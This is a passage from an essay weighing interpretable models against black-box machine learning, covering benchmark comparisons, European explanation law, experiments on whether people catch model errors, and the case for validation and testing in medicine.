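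Credit scoring provides a fairer test. In 2018 FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict whether borrowers would default, and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted an additive model that people could read directly. It predicted 73.8% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for the best black box, and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

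The difference of 0.8 points is too small to show that the additive model was better. On a test set of 2,000 borrowers, for example, each figure would have a margin of error of almost two points. But the result does show that the organisers were wrong to assume that entrants needed a black box. An accuracy of about 73% also suggests that the labels are noisy, and according to the theory, simple models should do well on noisy labels. However, this was one dataset, and the methods the entrants used are now eight years old.

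### Recent benchmarks

TabArena is a public benchmark that ranks methods on tables of data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, reports that the benchmark covers 51 datasets, of which 30 have yes-or-no labels, eight have more than two categories, and 13 have numeric targets. TabArena includes one strong interpretable method, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

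TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. If method A has a rating D points above method B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The table shows ratings from *TabArena* (2025), where each method was tuned and several versions of it were combined. The win rates follow from the formula. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's.

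| Method | Elo rating | Expected win rate against EBM | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 76% | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 71% | 9.1% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1292 | – | 14.4% |

Black-box models are usually more accurate than interpretable ones, contrary to the common view, repeated in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), that EBM is about as accurate as XGBoost. Simpler models are even less accurate. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the TabArena ranking from June 2026, places linear and logistic models more than 200 points below random forests.

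However, an Elo rating counts wins and ignores their size, so a method that always wins by a tiny amount gets a very high rating. The last column of the table is a better guide to the size of the differences. For yes-or-no labels, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the AUROC. Suppose the best method on some dataset has an AUROC of 0.900. A method with LightGBM's average gap would then have about 0.891, and one with EBM's would have about 0.883. A doctor might accept an AUROC that is 0.008 lower in exchange for a model they can check, but a lender with millions of customers might not.

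The strongest new competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a huge number of tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of these models, TabPFN, had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN's successor, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TabPFN-3 would do this well only about once in 1,100 tries.

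Rudin wrote in 2025 that complicated neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, because they can't. The credit results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of that remark, because the choice of method made a consistent difference even though loan default is a noisy outcome and one of Rudin's own examples. But the comparison was between two black boxes, so it doesn't show how far behind a good additive model would have been, and a consistent advantage can still be small.

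Additive models should fall furthest behind when an outcome depends on many inputs in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes this point but adds that these models remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones. Including terms for pairs of inputs, as Caruana and colleagues did, would let an additive model handle the example of the two gene variants, but not a case in which three variants mattered together.

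Rudin also objects that benchmarks of this kind fix the data in advance. They therefore leave out any accuracy that people gain by using a readable model to find bad data, as in the manhole project. This is a good reason to build a readable model early in a project, but a weaker reason to use one at the end, because a developer could find the mistakes with a readable model and then train a black box on the corrected data.

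Readable models can also be harder to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing time and expert knowledge, but argues that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra time and expertise.

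### Images, language and noisy outcomes

Nobody has produced a short rule list that recognises birds in photographs. Rudin explains this by distinguishing noisy problems from non-noisy ones. In a non-noisy problem, the input determines the label. If a photograph contains a chair, for example, the right answer is always "chair". A complicated model can keep improving on such a problem until it is almost perfect. In a noisy problem, the same input can have different labels, so even the best possible model makes mistakes, and a more complicated model soon starts to fit chance patterns in the training data.

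For yes-or-no labels, the lowest possible error rate is the average of

min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

where p(x) is the true probability of "yes" for a case with inputs x. If p(x) is 0.3 for everyone, no model can be right more than 70% of the time. This limit applies to simple and complicated models alike. How complicated a model must be to reach it depends on the shape of p(x), and noise in the labels doesn't make that shape simpler.

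Rudin's 2025 explanation, which is about noise, also differs from her 2019 claim, which was about structured data with meaningful inputs. Structured data is often noisy and images often aren't, because tables tend to describe people and photographs tend to show objects. But a table of chess positions is structured and has no noise, while a scan that doctors use to predict a future illness is a raw image with a noisy outcome.

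Breast cancer screening is a case of the second kind. Mirai is a neural network that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within five years. Rudin's group suspected that Mirai relied largely on differences between the left and right breasts. In 2024 the group published a simpler model, AsymMirai, which bases its estimate only on such differences and shows where in the image they are. On mammograms from about 82,000 women, AsymMirai had an AUROC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, AsymMirai had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for Mirai.

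AsymMirai shows that a single understandable idea can account for most of Mirai's ability to rank patients. The trade-off is some accuracy, since Mirai would correctly order about five more of every hundred pairs of women. AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable, because a neural network still measures how much the two breasts differ.

Prototype networks, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, have the same limitation, but they lose less accuracy. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the networks developers built them from. So the accuracy lost by making an image model interpretable depends heavily on how much of the model has to be readable. For language, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that has to express its outputs through a fixed set of concepts. Two training runs still produce different internal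 numbers, but users can compare the explanations because the concepts are the same.

### Two proposed rules and European law

Rudin proposed two rules in 2019. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance existed. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

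Both rules are meant to change incentives. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but it could hardly charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers of readable models a lump sum and then releasing the models to the public. She acknowledges that the first rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

The first rule would be hard to enforce, because somebody has to decide what counts as the same level of performance. In the FICO competition the readable model was slightly ahead, so the rule would have excluded the black boxes. On TabArena's average figures, a lender could keep its black box by pointing to an advantage of less than one AUROC point. The second rule would avoid this problem by giving regulators and customers both figures and letting them judge whether the difference justifies a black box. But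 a company could build a readable model carelessly and report the poor result. Rudin describes researchers doing much the same when they tune their own methods carefully and the competing ones badly. Regulators could guard against such carelessness by publishing the data or by running a tool such as PRAXIS themselves.

European law gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in 2019 that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete.

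The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that complaint in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

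The word "actually" matters because an explanation designed only to match a model's outputs could include factors the model never used. The ruling therefore seems to require more fidelity to the model than Rudin feared. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result. Rudin considers such counterfactual explanations inadequate for high-stakes decisions. The ruling also shows that a readable model isn't enough by itself, since a customer may not understand even a short formula.

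Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people who are seriously harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a person makes the final choice. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a delay could also affect when people can rely on it.

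None of these provisions limits the choice of model in the way Rudin proposed. A bank that refuses someone a loan may have to explain how it used their income and debts, but it doesn't have to find out whether a scorecard would have been just as accurate, or tell anyone if it was.

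## Whether people who can read a model find its errors

A readable model makes decisions safer only if its readers notice when it is wrong. Both the general case for interpretability and Rudin's case for readable models in courts and hospitals depend on this. Noticing an error takes more than following the calculation. Someone may see that a model adds $350,000 to the price of an apartment for each bathroom, but they still have to think about real apartments to suspect that its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is wrong.

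### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim have names for the three kinds of test described earlier. A test is application-grounded if the intended users do their real task or part of it, human-grounded if people do a simplified task, and functionally grounded if it measures a formal property without involving people.

The formal property can be as simple as the size of a decision tree. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) scores smaller trees as more explainable because this matches human intuition. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which builds a predictor from a method's explanations and measures how well it predicts the true outcome. The black box had an AUROC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations 0.895. The paper concludes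 that someone who keeps the black box and adds explanations loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

These figures suggest that the explanations contain a lot of information about the task. But a computer extracted that information, so we can't tell whether a doctor or loan officer could extract it too, or would notice a fault in the model.

Simplified tasks for people include forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees a case and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one. Suppose a model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and values an apartment at $1.2 million. Someone good at forward simulation could work out that the model would value the same apartment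 at $1.3 million if it had 100 more square feet. Someone good at counterfactual simulation could say that the apartment would need another bathroom, or 350 more square feet, to be valued at $1.55 million.

Both tasks test whether people understand the model, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. A person could get every answer right and still accept all the model's mistakes. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) add that people rarely have to predict a model's output at work. They cite an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

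### Experiments with readable models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both understanding and error detection in four human-grounded experiments. They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for nearly all of them, so the main difference was how the researchers presented the model.

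The short formula did make the model easier to understand, as people who saw it were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the formula with eight inputs were the worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model's predictions about as closely as people who saw the eight-input model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its estimates for these apartments were better than their own.

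To test whether people would notice the model's errors, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price estimate far too high.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of seeing the formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the price less |
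| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the national average | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a message that the layout was unusual | Without the message, people corrected the price less; with it, no clear effect |

In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed fairly accurately, so they may already have had an inflated figure in mind. Those who saw no formula apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed too low. But the guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left it out and, among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula still did worse. The researchers suspect information overload,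 in which people busy with the formula pay less attention to the apartment.

The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms at once. The message also worked only because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag such cases, and asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction.

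Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a partly readable model with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers. The model, a prototype network, estimated the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of training images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days when they saw the model's predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw the comparisons. The last improvement could easily be due to chance, and some clinicians did worse with the comparisons than without them.

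The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it, but they needed to know when not to. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often each clinician relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were, or didn't rely on it when it was less accurate. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with the comparisons, but the rise could again be due to chance. The study had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

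### Experiments with post-hoc explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran an application-grounded test with three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's black box approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones. Analysts review those in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. They can approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

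The team measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. The team estimated that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its price and that blocking a genuine one costs 0.8 times its price on average. Each row of the table covers 500 purchases, and the times include a ten-minute penalty for each purchase the analysts passed on.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
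|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Also a SHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Also a TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Also a LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Also a list of random inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
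| Also a list of irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Explanations from SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which also divides a prediction among the inputs, slowed them down again. None of the explanations significantly improved their decisions, and random inputs did about as well as real explanations. The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations, but each row contains only about 75 frauds, so the difference may be due to chance.

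The analysts made the most correct decisions with LIME but also lost the most revenue. This is possible because a missed fraud costs much more than a blocked purchase. An earlier study with the same analysts found that explanations improved accuracy, but half of the purchases in it were fraudulent and all mistakes counted equally.

The analysts also became more confident without becoming more accurate. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. They could tell that the random and irrelevant lists were poor, but this had little effect on their decisions.

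This experiment is much closer to real work than the apartment experiment, but it involved only three people. They also saw the different kinds of information in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparisons. But practice normally makes people faster, so it probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

Unlike these experiments, a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave professionals a faulty model. The trial involved 457 American hospital clinicians, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some patients without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model and some with predictions from a biased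 one. One biased model, according to Medical Xpress (2023), gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased models, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

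Jabbour says clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. This is harder with a highlighted region of an X-ray than with a written rule. A doctor who read "if the patient is 80 or over, predict pneumonia" would probably object, but the trial didn't test a readable model, so it can't show how many would.

Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The difference between the two AI conditions wasn't significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

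### Reviews and meta-analyses

Results are mixed across a larger number of studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. In the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, it improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice made clinicians trust the AI less, which is the effect a safety argument depends on. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

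Some positive results provide little evidence that people can find a model's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was always correct, so anything that persuaded clinicians to agree with it would have raised their accuracy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

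Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In most of these experiments, people never found out whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. When people had explanations but no feedback on their answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

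The result for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 of the 370 measurements, and no experiment compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback may also be hard to provide where it matters most. A judge, for example, may wait two years to learn whether someone reoffends, and can't learn whether a person kept in prison would have done so.

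The results may also be mixed because an explanation helps only if it gives the person useful information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies on this basis. Explanations helped people detect deceptive writing, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already work out. The fraud analysts may also have learned little from the explanations, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model used the same signals as the analysts.

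Explanations written to persuade did not help people outperform an AI in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Of the people who saw only the AI's predictions, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw persuasive ones.

Neither Vaccaro and colleagues nor Berger and colleagues compare readable models with post-hoc explanations, so their averages are weak evidence against Rudin, who also distrusts post-hoc explanations. The apartment experiments are more relevant to readable models. They show that a person can understand a model better and still be worse at correcting it.

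### Users and auditors

Defenders of interpretability can reply that most of these experiments tested users, who have to decide each case quickly. The fraud analysts took about a minute per purchase, and the clinicians who saw the ultrasound comparisons took about 20 seconds per image. A developer or auditor can spend days on a model before anyone uses it, examine every part and consult experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people to need different explanations when deciding at the bedside than when they have hours to study a model. The doctors who questioned the asthma pattern and the engineers who questioned the neutral cables were auditing models.

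An auditor can also prevent more harm than doctors can, because correcting a fault in the model prevents all the wrong predictions it would cause. Suppose a fault causes wrong predictions for 1,000 patients a year. If doctors catch one in ten, 900 go uncaught. An auditor with a 50% chance of finding the fault would prevent 500 wrong predictions a year on average. But an auditor can't examine each patient, so some errors will be visible only to the doctor.

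In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments around that flaw. They say this would have been harder with a black box. So the formula helped the researchers audit the model, even though it seemed to distract the participants.

The same explanation is unlikely to suit both jobs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, point out that a doctor may learn almost nothing from an explanation that helps an auditor with a background in computer science. They still defend interpretability for doctors, arguing that a less accurate interpretable model could lead to better care if doctors respond to it better or would refuse to use a black box. The experiments above give little evidence that doctors make better decisions when they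 can see a model's reasoning, and they don't test whether doctors would refuse to use a black box.

There is much less direct evidence about auditors than about users. Two experiments described earlier come close to testing auditors. People used LIME to improve a text classifier in one and rated flawed dog-breed classifiers in the other, but both experiments used post-hoc explanations.

The evidence discussed here on readable models consists of individual cases such as the pneumonia model, the manholes and the apartment formula. These cases prove that experts can find serious faults by reading a model, but they don't show how often experts succeed, because people are less likely to write about an inspection that missed something. They also don't show how many of the same faults the experts would have found by running a black box on well-chosen inputs.

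Researchers could measure whether people who can read a model find its errors by planting faults in the model, so that they know what there is to find. *Pando* (2026) describes a test of this kind for software methods. It trains models to follow a known decision rule, then tests whether access to a model's internal workings helps to recover the rule. Some of the models give a true account of their rule, some give a false one and some give none. If an evaluator can recover the rule from a model's answers alone, access to its internals adds nothing. In a similar experiment with people, half of a group of auditors could get a model's formula while the other half could only run the model. Researchers would then count how many planted faults each half found in a day.

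## Whether more testing could do the same work

If auditors who can only run a model find as many faults as auditors who can read it, developers could keep their black boxes and test them more widely. The case for wider testing is good, because researchers found many of the faults described so far by measuring something new. They found the bias in the health-cost software by counting chronic illnesses, and they confirmed the shortcuts in COVID-19 models by editing X-rays and using images from another region. A test can also catch a fault that nobody understands, because a model that fails at a new hospital loses accuracy there whatever the cause.

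### An AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, posed a thought experiment on Twitter. A cancer patient must choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

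Out of 1,000 patients, the AI surgeon would cure 100 more, and few people would give up 100 cures for an explanation. But the choice is this easy only if the two percentages are comparable. Lin and colleagues list what has to match before anyone can use a deployed system's records to compare it with something else, including the outcome, the opportunities for it to occur, the setting and the comparison group. For the surgeons, "cured" must mean the same thing, such as alive and free of cancer after five years. Both must also have operated on similar patients. These invented figures show what can happen otherwise:

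| | Early cancer | Cured | Advanced cancer | Cured | Cured overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 900 patients | 846 (94%) | 100 patients | 54 (54%) | 90% |
| Human surgeon | 400 patients | 380 (95%) | 600 patients | 420 (70%) | 80% |

Here the human surgeon does better with both groups, and much better with advanced cancer, but treats more of the difficult cases and so has a lower overall rate.

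The number of operations matters too. If the AI surgeon had cured 18 patients out of 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from 68% to 99%, so its true cure rate could be well below 80%. The records must also include patients who never came back for a check-up.

A randomised trial deals with most of these problems, because chance decides which surgeon each patient gets. With about 200 patients per surgeon, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. If a large trial at the patient's own hospital had produced Hinton's figures, banning the AI surgeon would be hard to justify. But Hinton assumes the 90% in his thought experiment, and critics of black boxes mainly doubt that the usual tests can establish such a figure.

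An AI surgeon's cure rate also differs from most classifiers' accuracy because it includes everything that happens to the patient, whereas a classifier's accuracy covers only its outputs, which a doctor still has to act on. However, no doctor can overrule an AI surgeon that works alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds the case against black boxes compelling for autonomous systems but not for medical AI as a whole.

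Human surgeons can also give reasons. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a neurosurgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm and can cite the patient's age, the risk of rupture and the results of similar operations, all of which the family can question. Hinton answers that people can't always explain themselves either. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives the example of a written number, which people recognise without being able to say how. Both points are correct, because a surgeon may be unable to say how they recognised an aneurysm on a scan but still able to justify not operating on it.

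In some decisions, the reasons matter almost as much as the result. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that disputes about withdrawing treatment often arise because doctors have not been open about the main reason, which may be that the treatment can't work or that the hospital is rationing it. A more accurate prognosis would not settle such a dispute if nobody could explain the prognosis.

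### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London had argued in 2019 that medicine should put tested performance before explanation. The argument has three premises:

1. Doctors are right to use treatments that work even if nobody knows how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.
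2. Medical theories about why treatments work are often wrong, so a careful trial is a better guide than a plausible explanation.
3. A less accurate model harms patients, because it misses more illnesses or leads to more unnecessary tests.

London concludes that, without evidence of benefits that outweigh these harms, a general preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

The second premise is the strongest. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers had hoped would protect them, and more of them developed the disease than people who took a placebo. A doctor who reads a model compares it with theories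 like these, and so might approve a bad rule or reject a good one.

London also reinterprets the pneumonia model. The model correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die under the usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find patients for whom that care was not enough. Using it to decide whom to admit would have been the mistake. London recommends specifying which decision a model is for and then testing it on that decision. This is sensible, but the 1990s team learned about the asthma pattern by reading a rule. A trial of the admission policy might also have exposed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

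The first premise is less convincing for software than for drugs. Grote replies in *The Allure of Simplicity* that claims about a model's performance carry over to new settings less reliably than drug effects shown in randomised trials. The Epic models' accuracy varied widely between hospitals, which supports this. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) add in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that medicine does require understanding for some tools. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because they need to know how the machines can fail.

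London also compares classifiers with treatments that have been shown to work in practice or in trials, and few classifiers have met that standard. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review, found that only a few studies had tested their models on data from other institutions. The comparison therefore supports London's demand for better trials, but it doesn't justify trusting models tested in the usual way.

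Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Other tools may achieve those ends without anyone understanding the model, so people should state their goal and look for the best way to reach it. A lender that wants to avoid discrimination, for instance, can compare how it treats equally creditworthy applicants from different groups.

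Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, which may differ from how the program reached it. A program could justify refusing a loan by showing that the repayments would exceed the applicant's income. But a justification like this can hide racial bias, since the same program might lend to white applicants with equally low incomes. Comparing the two groups would expose this, so Krishnan's approach can work if people combine several tools. It works least well for faults nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what the other tools should measure.

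Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that validation protects patients better than explanations of individual outputs. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out their reasoning. A post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the black box actually produced its output. A heat map also leaves doctors to guess what the model responded to in the highlighted area, and they tend to assume it was whatever they noticed themselves. Testing a system on many populations can show whether it improves patient outcomes and whether it works less well for marginalised groups. If it passes, doctors should use it without demanding an explanation for each patient.

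The earlier experiments with saliency maps support the first step of this argument. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate, although experiments on this have had mixed results. But neither objection to post-hoc explanations applies to a score card or a short rule list, so Rudin draws the opposite conclusion from those objections.

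### What wider testing involves

Outside validation means running a finished model on labelled cases from places that supplied none of its training data. It shows whether the model's accuracy carries over, and the original Epic sepsis model's accuracy did not. The main work is collecting and labelling the new cases. DeGrave and colleagues warned that a model with a good result could still be relying on a shortcut that works both in the new places and where it was trained.

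Subgroup reports, which give the accuracy for each group of patients separately, can require a very large sample. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points for one group takes about 250 patients with the disease from that group. If 3% of people have the disease and the group is a tenth of the population, a random sample would need more than 80,000 people to include enough of them.

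What a test can reveal also depends on which groups it compares. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, discuss IDx-DR, a program that American regulators approved to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Its trial found that race, ethnicity and sex had no significant effect on the program's accuracy. They point out that these categories are imprecise stand-ins for whatever affects the results. The sex recorded on a health card, for instance, may stand for hormones, anatomy or experiences of sexism.

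Stress tests change the inputs or the conditions on purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, kept each model the same and changed the software that ran it. Developers often test a model on one processor, but hospitals may run it on several at once. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two answers have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model gives. One model classified an abdominal CT scan correctly on the test system but labeled it a chest X-ray when run on two processors.

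The team then searched for tiny changes to images that left the answer correct on the test system but made it wrong on the other. The search succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with image-only models, and for 32% to 98% with models that also use text. These figures don't measure how often such errors happen by chance, because the team sought out the worst cases. But an ordinary test on one processor would miss these errors, and so would reading the model, since its weights are the same on both systems.

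In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the outputs from staff. This shows whether the data arrive in time and how many alerts the model would produce. It also avoids self-fulfilling predictions, because the outputs can't affect anyone's treatment. For the same reason, a silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the outputs.

Even an accurate diagnosis may not help the patient. For its trial, the IDx-DR team set minimum targets of 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity in advance. These targets were demanding, because eye specialists reportedly achieve only 33% to 73% sensitivity under similar conditions. But the trial didn't test whether patients saw a specialist sooner or had less severe disease later.

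A randomised trial like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend can measure such benefits. McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did not prove better than standard care. Detecting a small benefit requires a large trial. If a model reduced deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

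Monitoring continues after deployment and can catch changes that no earlier test could have included, such as a new scanner or a software update. Staff must record how often they use the model as well as how often it fails, because a hospital with fewer errors can have a higher error rate. For example, a hospital that reports six serious errors in 20,000 uses has two and a half times the error rate of one that reports 12 in 100,000. Lin and colleagues also warn that sites may define or record errors differently, so even these rates may not be comparable.

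### Faults that tests miss

Someone has to choose every test. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 760 groups that share two particular facts, such as women with diabetes. If a developer checked all 760 at the usual 5% significance level, about 38 would look unusual by chance even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Checking only a few could miss a real weakness in one of the others. A randomised trial avoids part of this problem, because a death counts whatever caused it. But its main result is an average, so it can miss harm to a small group if the model helps most patients.

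Monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected people. If a fault killed one patient in 10,000, hospitals would have to use the model on about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such death, and staff might not connect that death with the model.

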